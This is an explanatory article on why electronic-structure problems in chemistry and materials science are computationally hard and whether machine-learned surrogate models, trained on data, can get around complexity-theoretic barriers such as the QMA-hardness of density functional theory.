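# Can learned surrogate models get around complexity barriers in chemistry and materials design?

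## Why are molecules and materials hard to compute?

Computational chemists and materials scientists calculate how molecules and solids behave, such as how strongly two atoms bind, what colour of light a semiconductor emits, or whether a new crystal will fall apart. Nearly all of this behaviour follows from the equation describing electrons that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. Nobody can solve it exactly for more than a few dozen electrons, so researchers use approximations that give up some accuracy to save time. The newest approximations are machine-learning models, which are trained on many experiments or slow calculations and can often predict a new result in seconds. Computer scientists have proved that general versions of several of these problems are hard in a precise mathematical sense. Whether learned models get around those proofs depends on why the calculations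 are slow, and there is more than one reason.

### The size of the wavefunction

Chemists most often use the Schrödinger equation in the form ĤΨ = EΨ. Its inputs are the positions and charges of the atomic nuclei and the number of electrons. The wavefunction, Ψ, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. The Hamiltonian, Ĥ, is an operation that accounts for the electrons' motion, their attraction to the nuclei and their repulsion from each other. Solving the equation means finding a wavefunction that Ĥ changes only by multiplying it by a fixed number E, the energy. Chemists usually want the lowest possible E, the ground-state energy, because differences between ground-state energies determine which structures are stable and which reactions release heat.

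Molecules and materials are hard to compute because electrons repel each other. One therefore cannot solve for each electron separately and combine the answers, and the wavefunction has to cover every joint arrangement. On a very coarse grid, with 10 points along each of three dimensions, the wavefunction of one electron takes 10³, or 1,000, numbers. Two electrons take 1,000 × 1,000, because every position of one can go with every position of the other, and N electrons take 10³ᴺ. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, so their wavefunction takes 10⁸⁴ numbers.

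Walter Kohn, who shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, used the name "exponential wall" for the way the number of parameters grows with the number of electrons. He roughly estimated that a molecule with 100 electrons would need about 10¹⁵⁰ adjustable parameters. For comparison, *Nobel Lecture* (Kohn, 1999) quotes an estimate of 10⁸⁰ for the protons, neutrons and similar particles in the accessible universe. Kohn warned that only the logarithm of an estimate like his should be taken seriously, but a logarithm of 150 is still discouraging.

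Practical programs avoid such grids. They build the wavefunction as a sum of terms called determinants, each of which places the electrons in a particular set of orbitals (one-electron building blocks). This is far more compact, but the number of terms still grows very rapidly. The largest exact calculation reported as of 2025 was of a single magnesium atom (Shayit, Liao and colleagues, 2025, *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction*). It distributed the atom's 12 electrons over 100 orbitals in every possible way, which gives about 10¹⁵ terms, and took 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes of a supercomputer. Storing one uncompressed list of coefficients would have taken 16 petabytes, and the method needed seven such lists, so the team devised a lossless compression that fitted them all into 457 terabytes. Adding a thirteenth electron in the same 100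 orbitals would multiply the number of terms by nearly seven. Even a calculation of this size is exact only for the chosen set of orbitals.

Rough answers are often not accurate enough, because chemistry depends on small differences between large energies. Whitfield, Love and Aspuru-Guzik (2012), in *Computational Complexity in Electronic Structure*, use carbon as an example. The electrons of one carbon atom have a total energy of about 37.8 hartrees (the atomic unit of energy), while the energy of a carbon-hydrogen bond is 0.16 hartrees. Chemists usually aim for an error below 1 kilocalorie per mole, called chemical accuracy. That is about 0.0016 hartrees, or 1/24,000 of the carbon atom's energy.

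### What chemists calculate instead

Chemists can partly avoid this difficulty. Kohn pointed out that the quantities that interest them, such as the total energy, depend on far fewer variables than the wavefunction does, and that a wavefunction that is badly wrong as a whole can still give an accurate energy. The field's working methods all exploit this in some way.

Classical force fields need the least computation. They leave out the electrons and treat atoms as particles that attract and repel each other according to simple formulas. In the Lennard-Jones formula for noble gases, for instance, two atoms attract at a distance and repel when they come too close. Sandberg, Dusson and Lam (2026), in *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields*, note that such formulas allow simulations of billions of atoms over long times. They add that the results are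 mostly good only for qualitative studies, and that someone with physical intuition has to find a suitable formula for each kind of material.

Density functional theory (DFT) keeps the electrons but replaces the many-electron wavefunction with the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are, so describing table salt on the coarse grid above takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. Kohn and Pierre Hohenberg showed in 1964 that the density alone determines the ground-state energy, and a year later Kohn and Lu Sham turned this result into equations that a computer can solve one electron at a time.

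One term of those equations, the exchange-correlation functional, contains all the effects of electrons on each other that are hard to compute. A functional takes a function, here the density, and returns a number, here an energy. With the exact functional, DFT would give exact energies. Nobody has it in a usable form (theorems from complexity theory bear on why), so chemists choose among approximations, of which Sargsyan and Hsu (2026), in *Position*, count more than 400. The computing time for a standard DFT calculation grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, which in practice limits it to systems of up to thousands of atoms.

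Coupled cluster theory returns to the wavefunction. It starts from the single best arrangement of electrons in orbitals, then corrects for electrons moving to other orbitals one at a time ("singles") and two at a time ("doubles"), with an estimate for three at a time ("triples"). This version is abbreviated CCSD(T), and chemists treat it as their gold standard. It can reach chemical accuracy, but its computing time grows as N⁷, and *Machine-learning interatomic potentials achieving CCSD(T) accuracy for systems with extended covalent networks* (Ikeda, Forslund and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit for routine use at a few dozen atoms. When no single arrangement of the electrons dominates, as in many transition-metal compounds or in a bond that is halfway to breaking, the starting point is wrong and the corrections become unreliable. Chemists call this condition strong correlation, and the standard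 approximations in DFT also fail under it.

The exponents matter more than they may seem to. The table shows the effect of making a system ten times larger, and of using a computer 1,000 times faster.

| Method | Growth of cost | Cost of a system ten times larger | Time, if the small system took an hour | Gain from a computer 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical force field | N | 10 times | 10 hours | a system 1,000 times larger |
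| DFT | N³ | 1,000 times | 6 weeks | a system 10 times larger |
| CCSD(T) | N⁷ | 10 million times | 1,100 years | a system 2.7 times larger |
| Full wavefunction on the coarse grid | 10³ᴺ | 10⁵⁴ times (from 2 electrons to 20) | not worth stating | one more electron |

These growth rates are for the textbook version of each method, and some implementations have lower ones. Electrons that are far apart barely affect each other's motion, so local versions of CCSD(T) save time by treating distant pairs crudely or leaving them out. Ikeda and colleagues report that these versions can come close to linear growth and handle a few hundred atoms.

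### What "hard" means

The proofs that these problems are hard come from complexity theory, which studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input. Theorists call a method efficient if its running time grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input size N (N², N³, even N⁷). They mostly study yes-or-no questions, since answering enough of them can determine a number, and they sort these questions into classes.

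P contains the questions that an ordinary computer can answer in polynomial time. One example is whether a list of 100 students includes any two whom the dean has forbidden to live together, which a computer can answer by checking 4,950 pairs.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which an ordinary computer can quickly check a proposed solution that proves the answer is yes. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives the standard illustration, in which the same dean has 400 students, 100 dormitory places and a list of incompatible pairs. The question is whether the dean can choose 100 students without including any of those pairs. A proposed group is easy to check, but there are about 10⁹⁶ possible groups, and nobody knows a method for finding a valid one that is fast on every list.

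QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP. The proposed solution is a quantum state, and a quantum computer checks it. A typical problem concerns a collection of quantum spins, which are like tiny magnets that obey quantum mechanics. The task is to decide whether their lowest energy is below a certain value, given how strongly they act on each other. A quantum computer supplied with the right state could check the answer by measuring the state's energy. Finding that state is difficult, and theorists believe that in general it is difficult even for quantum computers.

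A problem is "hard" for a class if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in that class. An example comes from simple, non-quantum magnets that can only point up or down, where some neighbours prefer to align and others to oppose. Whitfield and colleagues cite a proof that finding their lowest-energy arrangement is NP-hard even on a grid only two layers thick. A fast method for all such grids would therefore also give a fast method for the dean's housing problem.

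All of this assumes that P and NP differ, which almost every theorist believes but nobody has proved. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, about calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this conjecture a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but proving it does not settle whether P and NP differ. Five days later Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, were still writing about what would follow if an AI solved P versus NP.

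Hardness results of this kind also describe the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs the problem allows. For the magnets, that is some complicated mixture of preferences. If every pair of neighbours prefers to align, they all point the same way, and the solution can be found without a computer. The inputs that come up in practice can be much easier than the worst case. Propane, the fuel in camping stoves, has 26 electrons, and an exact calculation with even the smallest standard set of orbitals involves 1.3 × 10¹² terms. Only a tiny share of these contribute noticeably. Loos, Damour and colleagues (2024), in *Go Green*, selected those terms and matched the exact energy to within about a millionth of a hartree with a fraction of the computation. Propane is an easy molecule, though, and strongly correlated systems are probably harder. *The computational complexity of density functional theory*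 (2013) says that a worst-case proof "does not give any indication of the distance from the wall", so it doesn't help to tell easy systems from hard ones.

### Three different obstacles

Arguments about what computers can and cannot do for chemistry often run together three obstacles that have different remedies.

The computing resources needed for the full wavefunction grow exponentially with the number of electrons, so better hardware barely helps. The last row of the table shows that a machine a thousand times faster can handle only one more electron. The only hope is to avoid the general problem by exploiting structure in the particular molecule, as the propane calculation did.

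A calculation can also take too long even when its running time is polynomial. Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows as N⁷, but a chemist can't use a calculation that takes 1,100 years. Much of the everyday frustration in the field comes from problems like this. For example, a group that wants DFT results for a million candidate crystals has a tractable problem but not enough computer time. Faster hardware and better algorithms do help with these problems, as does any method that gives nearly the same answer with less computation.

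Missing information is a separate difficulty, because no amount of computing can supply it. An exact solution of the Schrödinger equation for a perfect silicon crystal would not tell us how well a particular piece of silicon conducts electricity, since traces of boron or phosphorus can change the conductivity by orders of magnitude. Conductivity also depends on the silicon's temperature, whether it is crystalline or glassy, and how its maker melted and cooled it. Someone has to measure these factors or control them while making the sample.

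### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is trained on the results of a slow calculation or experiment so that it can predict new results quickly. If the slow step is a calculation, it is called the reference calculation. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) describes surrogates as attractive because the slow step sets the pace of discovery, and a surrogate can score millions of candidates in the time that one such calculation or experiment takes.

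*Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) describes the usual workflow as a loop. Researchers collect results from simulations, experiments and databases, convert each material into a list of numbers (a "fingerprint"), and train a model that takes the fingerprint and predicts the property they want. They use the predictions to choose new candidates, test these with a simulation or experiment, and add the results to the training data.

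Researchers still have to do heavy computation to produce a surrogate's training data, so they save computation overall only if they then use the surrogate often enough. A surrogate also tends to reproduce the errors of the method that generated its training data, such as DFT. Its accuracy can drop sharply on inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike its training data. *BLIPs* (2025) names rare chemical compositions and structures far from equilibrium as common cases where surrogates for DFT fail.

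Four kinds of tool put this idea to work, and they approximate quite different things:

- A machine-learned interatomic potential approximates the energy and forces that DFT or coupled cluster would give for a set of atoms at known positions.
- A neural density functional approximates the exchange-correlation functional, the one missing part of DFT, and leaves the rest of the calculation in place.
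- A protein structure predictor such as AlphaFold approximates the result of a laboratory measurement, the three-dimensional shape of a protein, from the sequence of its amino acids.
- An autonomous laboratory uses a surrogate to approximate the outcomes of experiments that nobody has done yet, chooses the next experiment on that basis, and has machines carry it out.

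## What do the hardness proofs say?

The exchange-correlation functional, the missing part of DFT, is hard to compute in the complexity theorist's sense. *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (Schuch and Verstraete, 2007) proved that a fast and accurate method for computing it could be used to solve every problem in QMA quickly, and therefore every problem in NP. How much this restricts work on real molecules depends on the proof's assumptions.

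### The theorem about density functional theory

DFT writes the ground-state energy as a minimum over all possible electron densities ρ:

E₀ = min over ρ of { V·ρ + F[ρ] }

The potential V describes the effect of everything outside the electrons, which in an ordinary molecule is the pull of the nuclei. V·ρ means multiplying the potential by the density at every point and summing, which is easy to compute. F, the universal functional, gives the lowest combined energy of motion and mutual repulsion that electrons can have while producing the density ρ. Theorists call it universal because it does not depend on V, so the same F applies to a water molecule and a block of iron. Kohn and Sham's equations handle the larger parts of F separately, and the remainder is the exchange-correlation functional.

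Schuch and Verstraete apply this formula to the Hubbard model, a standard simplified description of electrons in a solid. The electrons sit on a square grid and can hop between neighbouring sites, and two electrons on the same site repel each other with an energy U. In the version used for the proof, each site also has its own magnetic field, which acts on the electron spins there. Real electrons obeying the Schrödinger equation behave almost exactly like this if V is a grid of extremely narrow wells plus the magnetic fields. DFT therefore applies to the model, with the same F as for any other system.

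Finding the lowest energy of this model is QMA-hard. To prove it, Schuch and Verstraete start from a grid of quantum spins with adjustable couplings, a problem others had already shown to be QMA-hard. In the Hubbard model the couplings are all alike and only the magnetic fields can vary, so the proof encodes the adjustable couplings in the fields, using small constructions called gadgets. A gadget places an extra spin between two others and pins it with a strong field. The pinned spin can flip only briefly, but these flips make the outer two spins act as if they were coupled directly. The direction of the field on the middle spin sets the strength of that coupling. Several layers of gadgets replace each original coupling with a line of 16 identical ones. Electrons in the Hubbard model behave like these identically coupled spins when U is very large and each site holds one electron.

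If someone could compute F quickly for any density, they could also find the QMA-hard energy quickly. Each density here takes only four numbers per site, one for the charge and three for the direction of the spin. F is also convex, or bowl-shaped, so a search can't get stuck in a separate valley, and standard algorithms can find the bottom in polynomial time. Computing F must therefore be QMA-hard too.

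This applies to any fast procedure for F, whether a person wrote it or a computer fitted it to data. Unless QMA equals P, a trained network that gave F quickly and accurately for every density would contradict the theorem's consequences, just as a formula would. Hardness proofs are therefore no reason to prefer one kind of approximation over another, although Sargsyan and Hsu cite this kind of result in arguing that quantum chemistry will inevitably move to machine learning. The computation used in training complicates the comparison, and other theorems deal with it.

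Replacing the density of single electrons with the richer density of electron pairs does not remove the hardness either. The energy becomes easy to compute, but deciding which pair densities real electrons can produce is QMA-hard.

### How artificial are the hard cases?

The hard inputs in this proof look nothing like molecules. In one layer of gadgets, the pinning field has a strength of N⁹²q²³/512, where N is the number of spins, 1/q is the required precision, and the original couplings have a strength of at most 1. For ten spins, that is more than 10⁸⁹. The proof requires only that the strength grow polynomially, which it does. Schuch and Verstraete expect that a different construction would need much weaker fields. Even so, *The computational complexity of density functional theory* acknowledges that the whole problem is encoded in the local magnetic fields, and that in 2013 nobody had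 a proof for electric fields alone.

*Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021), by Bryan O'Gorman and colleagues, proves hardness without the magnetic fields. It shows that finding the ground-state energy within a fixed set of orbitals, called a basis, is QMA-complete, meaning both QMA-hard and in QMA. The proof encodes the problem in the shapes of the orbitals, which are tailored to each problem, whereas chemists take theirs from standard lists.

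An unreleased OpenAI model has since produced a proof without either device. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the theorem as "QMA-hardness of continuum Coulomb energy", and it is one of the 372 results whose release Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). It concerns electrons in ordinary continuous space and nuclei of charge one, like hydrogen's. This is much closer to chemistry, and it rules out the possibility that the hardness came only from the magnetic fields. However, the nuclei may still sit anywhere. Leimkuhler, Kronenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum algorithm for weakly correlated molecular electronic ground states with sub-quintic scaling*, point out that the difficulty can vary with the restrictions on their arrangement. In a stable molecule the arrangement is severely restricted, because the nuclei settle where the forces on them balance.

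### Hartree-Fock, proteins and crystals

The Hartree-Fock method, which usually supplies the starting point for coupled cluster, searches for the single determinant with the lowest energy. In an appendix, Schuch and Verstraete prove that finding it is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard but an ordinary computer can check a solution quickly, in this case by computing the energy from the orbitals. To prove hardness, they encode the up-or-down magnets on a two-layer grid as pairs of orbitals. A large energy penalty keeps exactly one electron in each pair, and the orbital it occupies represents up or down. The proof assumes that one can set the interactions between orbitals at will, which isn't possible in real molecules. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* extends the result to Kohn-Sham calculations, so finding the best solution can be hard even with an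 approximate functional.

Chemists nevertheless run Hartree-Fock and DFT calculations every day. They usually say that the computing time for Hartree-Fock grows as the cube of the size of the system. As Whitfield and colleagues remark, this leaves out the calculations that fail to converge until someone adjusts the settings by hand. The programs also return a good solution without proving that it has the lowest energy. For most molecules that is enough, so Hartree-Fock is perhaps the clearest case in chemistry of an NP-complete problem that is routinely solved well enough in practice.

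For proteins, the best-known proofs concern the hydrophobic-polar model. It reduces the 20 amino acids to two kinds, those that avoid water and those that don't, and places the chain on a grid with one amino acid at each point. Each contact between two water-avoiding amino acids that are not neighbours in the chain lowers the energy. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the lowest-energy fold on a cubic grid is NP-complete, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat square grid. Both proofs allow any sequence, so they don't show that the problem is hard for the particular sequences that living cells make, which are the ones AlphaFold learned from.

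Materials scientists called crystal structure prediction NP-hard for years without a proof. In 2020 Duncan Adamson and colleagues proved this for a restricted version, in which one starts with too many ions at fixed positions and chooses which to remove so that the rest have the lowest possible energy. Like the protein model, this version replaces quantum mechanics with a simple energy formula. Computing the energy of any one arrangement is quick, but there are too many arrangements to try. A surrogate that predicts energies faster speeds up each trial without reducing the number of arrangements.

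Neither "NP-hard" nor "QMA-hard" means "takes exponential time". Many theorists used to assume something close to this, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, needs time that grows exponentially with its number of variables. OpenAI's models proved the hypothesis false in October 2026, as Moon reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026). If P and NP differ, the time for 3-SAT still outgrows every polynomial in the problem's size, but a function can outgrow every polynomial and still grow far more slowly than an exponential. For example, 2 to the power √N is about 1,000 at N = 100, while 2ᴺ is about 10³⁰.

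### How much accuracy is enough?

The Schuch-Verstraete theorem is about very accurate answers. The problem is to decide whether the energy lies below one value or above another, given that it does not lie in between. The distance between the two values is the required accuracy, and the proof lets it shrink as an inverse power of the number of electrons N, such as 1/N² or 1/N³. Schuch and Verstraete say that in practice "much lower (e.g. constant) accuracies will typically suffice", and that DFT is a highly successful method.

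A "constant" error can be fixed in absolute terms or fixed as a fraction of the total energy. Chemical accuracy is a fixed error for the whole molecule, and because the total energy grows with the size of the molecule, that error becomes a smaller fraction of it. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* uses this to defend the theorists' convention, since rescaling all energies to fit the same range turns a fixed error into a shrinking one. But Cade, Folkertsma and colleagues (2022) note in *Improved Hardness Results for the Guided Local Hamiltonian Problem* that chemists need a rescaled error of about 1/n for a system described by n quantum bits, while the paper's hardness proofs apply only to errors that shrink faster than that.

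The other meaning is a fixed error per atom, so the total error may grow with the system. This often suits a large piece of material, where one wants the energy per atom. Cade and colleagues describe a result by Sevag Gharibian and François Le Gall showing that an ordinary computer can solve this version of the problem efficiently if it is also given a guiding state, meaning a reasonable approximation to the true wavefunction.

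| Error allowed in the total energy | Where it comes up | What theorists have proved |
|---|---|---|
| Grows in proportion to the system | Fixed error per atom | Easy for an ordinary computer with a good guiding state |
| Stays fixed | Chemical accuracy for a whole molecule | QMA-hard for freely placed nuclei, as Leimkuhler and colleagues cite the OpenAI theorem |
| Shrinks as a power of the system's size | The Schuch-Verstraete theorem | QMA-hard; with a nearly perfect guiding state, still as hard as anything a quantum computer can solve quickly |

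Nobody knows whether the task in the top row is QMA-hard without a guiding state. The quantum PCP conjecture would imply that it is, at least for some artificial systems. Ordinary complexity theory already has problems that stay hard even when a generous error is allowed. In one version of 3-SAT, random guessing satisfies 7/8 of the conditions on average, and it is NP-hard to do reliably better.

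The table implies that a surrogate with a small error per atom can have a large total error for a big molecule. This is a problem for reaction energies, which depend on differences between totals. Chemists constantly rely on the errors on the two sides of a reaction being similar enough to mostly cancel, but no theorem guarantees the cancellation.

### Do ordinary molecules show exponential difficulty?

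The best evidence on typical molecules comes from an argument about whether quantum computers will calculate ground-state energies exponentially faster than ordinary computers, as their promoters often say. For this to hold across chemistry, ordinary methods would have to need exponential time on typical molecules, and quantum computers would have to avoid it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) examined both conditions in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* and found no evidence for an exponential advantage across chemistry.

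Lee and colleagues first looked at iron-sulfur clusters, groups of metal and sulfur atoms found in many enzymes. The most famous is the FeMo-cofactor in nitrogenase, the enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. It has seven iron atoms and one molybdenum atom, and its electrons are strongly correlated. The standard quantum algorithm for calculating ground-state energy needs a starting state that resembles the ground state. They found that the weight of the best single determinant in the ground state falls exponentially with the number of metal atoms, to about 10⁻⁷ for the FeMo-cofactor. A quantum computer starting from that determinant would have to repeat the calculation about ten million times. An ordinary computer can build better starting states, but if it can get close enough to the ground state for this purpose, it may be able to calculate the energy as well.

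Lee and colleagues then tested ordinary methods. For the nitrogen molecule, the error of coupled cluster shrank at a rate that suggests polynomial computing time. For alkanes, the chain molecules in petrol and candle wax, the computing time of local coupled cluster grew about linearly with chain length, while the error per carbon atom against experiment stayed constant. They also report that several methods now describe much of the behaviour of the Hubbard model reasonably accurately without exponential computing time. Schuch and Verstraete proved QMA-hardness for a version of this model with a specially chosen magnetic field at every site.

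The alkane results suggest that much of chemistry is easy for ordinary computers. The iron-sulfur results suggest only that some of the rest may be hard for quantum computers too, which weakens the case for quantum advantage without making the clusters any easier to calculate. Lee and colleagues say they have not proved anything, partly because nobody can define "generic" chemistry precisely.

*Barriers to dequantization of near-term molecular electronic structure methods* (2025) presents complexity-theoretic evidence that some calculations on strongly correlated molecules are hard, and suggests that large ones will need a quantum computer. This is a serious objection to the idea that all useful chemistry is easy, but it has little bearing on the alkanes.

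Leimkuhler and colleagues accept that strongly correlated molecules make up a small fraction of molecules in their usual shapes. Their quantum algorithm handles the weakly correlated majority, which are the easier cases. It assumes that the gap between the lowest energy and the next one does not shrink as the molecule grows, which they checked on chains of up to 64 units of the amino acid alanine. The number of operations then grows as about n⁴·⁸, where n is the number of orbitals, compared with n⁷ for standard CCSD(T). This speedup would be useful, but it is only polynomial. *What is a good use case for quantum computers?* (2025) likewise treats polynomial speedups as the more realistic prospect.

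Typical molecules probably do not show exponential difficulty, but this conclusion rests on calculations rather than a theorem. Leimkuhler and colleagues note that nobody has proved how the error of coupled cluster grows with the size of a molecule. The tested molecules are also a biased sample, because chemists can most easily test their methods on molecules where some method already works. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that solids related to the iron-sulfur clusters remain challenging. Surrogates therefore have few reliable reference calculations to train on where correlation is strong.

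### Nature does not solve the hard cases either

If every physical process would take an astronomically long time to reach a lowest-energy state, a material will not reach it either. The up-or-down magnets in the Hartree-Fock proof have real counterparts called spin glasses, such as copper with a little manganese in it. When physicists cool a spin glass, its spins freeze into a disordered pattern and keep rearranging slowly throughout the experiment. Similarly, the atoms in window glass would have lower energy as a crystal, but they lose the ability to move around before they can form one.

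The energy of the ideal ground state is then the wrong thing to calculate, because an engineer wants to know about the glass that came out of the furnace, and its structure depends on how fast it cooled. Diamond is a milder case. Graphite is more stable at ordinary pressure, but diamonds last for billions of years, so a search that kept only the most stable form of carbon would miss a useful material.

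Proteins fit the same pattern. Natural selection has favoured sequences that fold reliably, often within seconds, whereas a random sequence usually has no single stable shape. Even natural proteins do not always end up in their lowest-energy state. Many can clump into amyloid fibrils, like those found in Alzheimer's disease, and for some of them the fibril is more stable than the working protein. Cells survive because the change is slow and they have machinery that helps proteins fold and removes those that misfold.

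This argument has a limit that matters for chemistry. The electrons in most molecules quickly reach their ground state. A quantum computer could in principle simulate this process, so these molecules are unlikely to be among the QMA-hard cases. But an ordinary computer may not be able to simulate it efficiently, and every surrogate model in use today runs on an ordinary computer.

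## Can learning from data make a hard problem easy?

The hardness proofs concern programs that get only the problem itself, whereas a surrogate model also gets solved examples. Theorists have proved that, under standard assumptions, a simple learner with enough examples can predict some quantities that no efficient program can compute without them. How much this helps chemists depends on which systems the theorems cover and on who produces the examples.

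### How examples can replace a computation

Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2020), in *Power of data in quantum machine learning*, give a simple case. A list of p numbers, x, sets the starting state of a quantum system. The system evolves for a while, and then someone measures it. The average result is

f(x) = sum over k and l of Bₖₗ xₖ xₗ

The evolution affects f only through the coefficients Bₖₗ. An ordinary program that could quickly compute f for every possible evolution could also quickly do anything a quantum computer can do quickly, which theorists think is impossible. But for any one evolution, f is just a quadratic formula with p² unknown coefficients. If p is 10, a few hundred measured results may be enough to fit all 100 coefficients by regression, without using quantum mechanics.

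The number of examples needed to reach an average error of ε grows as p²/ε², which is manageable only while p is small. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their example assumes about as many data points as the formula has coefficients.

### Predicting one ground state from others

Huang, Kueng and colleagues (2022) later proved a theorem about ground states, which are closer to what chemists need. *Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems* considers n qubits (quantum bits, which behave like the spins of the last section) on a chain or grid, each interacting only with others nearby. A list of parameters sets the strengths of the interactions. The task is to use data from the ground states at randomly chosen parameter values to predict properties of the ground state at new values.

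The systems must be gapped, meaning that the difference between the lowest energy and the next one stays above some fixed amount however large the system is. They must also belong to the same phase, so that any of them can be gradually turned into any other without closing the gap. Within a gapped phase, the systems' properties change without sudden jumps. Water is a rough comparison, since its density changes gently as it cools but jumps when it freezes, which makes measurements on warm water a poor guide to ice.

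To collect training data, an experimenter prepares the ground state for each training setting and measures every qubit once, choosing one of three directions at random for each qubit. The prediction for a new setting is a weighted sum of these measurement results, with weights that depend on how the new setting compares with the old ones. This works because a smoothly varying function is close to a sum of a limited number of low-frequency waves, and a polynomial number of examples is enough to determine them. The guarantee covers the average error over all settings, so individual predictions can still be badly wrong.

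Huang and colleagues also proved that no efficient ordinary program can match this guarantee without data, unless NP-complete problems have fast randomized solutions. They start from a 3-SAT puzzle with exactly one solution and lay it out on a grid of qubits so that the lowest-energy arrangement encodes the solution. Every energy is a whole number, so the gap is at least 1. A program that could predict each qubit's direction, even roughly, would solve the puzzle.

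In the basic version of the proof, however, the parameters have no effect, so every setting has the same ground state. The learner does well because every training example already contains the solution. Huang and colleagues point out that preparing these ground states must be NP-hard, so no laboratory could be expected to supply the data. They write that the result "does not usefully characterize the computational power of data under realistic conditions."

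They therefore add an example whose data someone could actually obtain. Its ground state encodes the prime factors of a large number. A quantum computer could find the factors, prepare the state and measure it, and an ordinary computer could then learn from the measurements. If factoring is hard for ordinary computers, a program without the data could not solve the problem as efficiently. Here, data makes a hard problem easy, but they call the example contrived, and producing the data requires a large quantum computer.

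Their numerical tests are less contrived. In one, a model trained on 20 settings of a chain of 51 atoms predicted local properties at new settings well, even though the training settings came from three phases and the theorem covers only one. This is good evidence that interpolation works. But the training data came from an established method that runs on ordinary computers. Since ordinary computers could already solve these systems, the test is no evidence that interpolation gets past a complexity barrier.

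### How much data does the learner need?

The number of examples the original theorem requires grows as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error. If the exponent were exactly 1/ε, a system with 100 parameters would need 10²⁰ examples to reach an ε of 0.1. Huang and colleagues proved that no method can do fundamentally better without further assumptions.

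Lewis, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved machine learning algorithm for predicting ground state properties*, added the assumption that the layout of the qubits is known. In a gapped ground state, correlations decay exponentially with distance, so the properties of a small region depend almost entirely on nearby parameters. The learner can therefore treat a large system as a sum of small patches, and each training example provides data on every patch. The amount of data needed then grows only as the logarithm of the number of qubits, so going from 100 qubits to a million triples it.

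Wanner, Lewis and colleagues (2024) removed the remaining logarithmic growth in *Predicting Ground State Properties*. Both teams checked the predicted growth on simulated systems of up to 45 qubits.

| Theorem | Examples needed at a fixed accuracy | Assumptions beyond gap and phase |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A power of the number of parameters | None |
| Lewis and colleagues | Proportional to log n | The learner knows the layout |
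| Wanner and colleagues | The same for every n | The learner knows the layout and the property to predict. A neural network can do without knowing the property, under conditions on the training settings and the interactions |

These theorems assume that only neighbours interact, but electrons repel each other at long range. *Artificial intelligence for representing and characterizing quantum systems*, a 2025 review, describes an extension of the logarithmic result to some long-range interactions.

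The theorems are further restricted because their fixed accuracy applies to properties measured on a scale from −1 to 1. For the total energy, a fixed error on this scale is a fixed error per particle, the easier kind of accuracy discussed in the last section. Chemical accuracy for a whole molecule requires the error ε on this scale to shrink as the molecule grows. Bandyopadhyay, Molteni and colleagues (2026), in *Provable learning separation for predicting time-evolution of quantum many-body systems*, note that the amount of data required then grows quasi-polynomially with the size of the system. This can be faster than any fixed power of the size, but it is still far slower than exponential growth.

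### Trained weights as stored advice

Complexity theorists studied computation with help prepared in advance long before modern machine learning. The class P/poly contains the yes-or-no questions that an ordinary computer can answer in polynomial time if it also receives a string of "advice". The advice can't be longer than some polynomial in the input size, and it must be the same for all inputs of a given size. Theorists call this non-uniform computation, because each input size may have its own advice. Sargsyan and Hsu describe training a neural network as discovering the advice, and the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) as storing it.

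This is a helpful way to think about surrogates, but P/poly is a very broad class because its definition puts no condition on how anyone obtains the advice. As *Shadows of quantum machine learning* (2023) notes, it even contains undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve. Suppose the question for size n is whether the nth computer program on some list ever stops running. No algorithm answers this correctly for every n, but one bit of advice for each n is enough. So good weights may exist even if no one can find them. Pérez-Guijarro (2024) proved in *On classical advice, sampling advice and complexity assumptions for learning separations* that training examples from a fixed distribution are strictly weaker than arbitrary advice.

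Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed that if P/poly, which allows arbitrary advice, contained all of NP, the "polynomial hierarchy" would collapse. This hierarchy is a series of classes built on top of NP, and most theorists believe that each level is harder than the one below. The result answers a question the last section left open about DFT, whether a long enough training run could get around the hardness of the universal functional. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no network of polynomial size can give the functional quickly and accurately for every density, however much computation went into its weights.

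Chemists don't need correct answers for every density, though. Pérez-Guijarro distinguishes worst-case learning, where the model must be right on every input, from average-case learning, where it must be right only on the most likely inputs. Karp and Lipton's result limits the worst case, so a surrogate that works for nearly all the molecules chemists study but fails on some strange ones would not contradict it.

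### Ground states that stay hard to learn

Some ground-state problems remain hard for ordinary computers even when they have examples to learn from. *Exponential quantum advantages in learning quantum observables from classical data* (Molteni, Gyurik and Dunjko, 2024) constructs systems whose ground state records the steps of a quantum computation, so that measuring it reveals the computation's result. The gap in these systems shrinks as they grow, so the theorems above don't apply to them.

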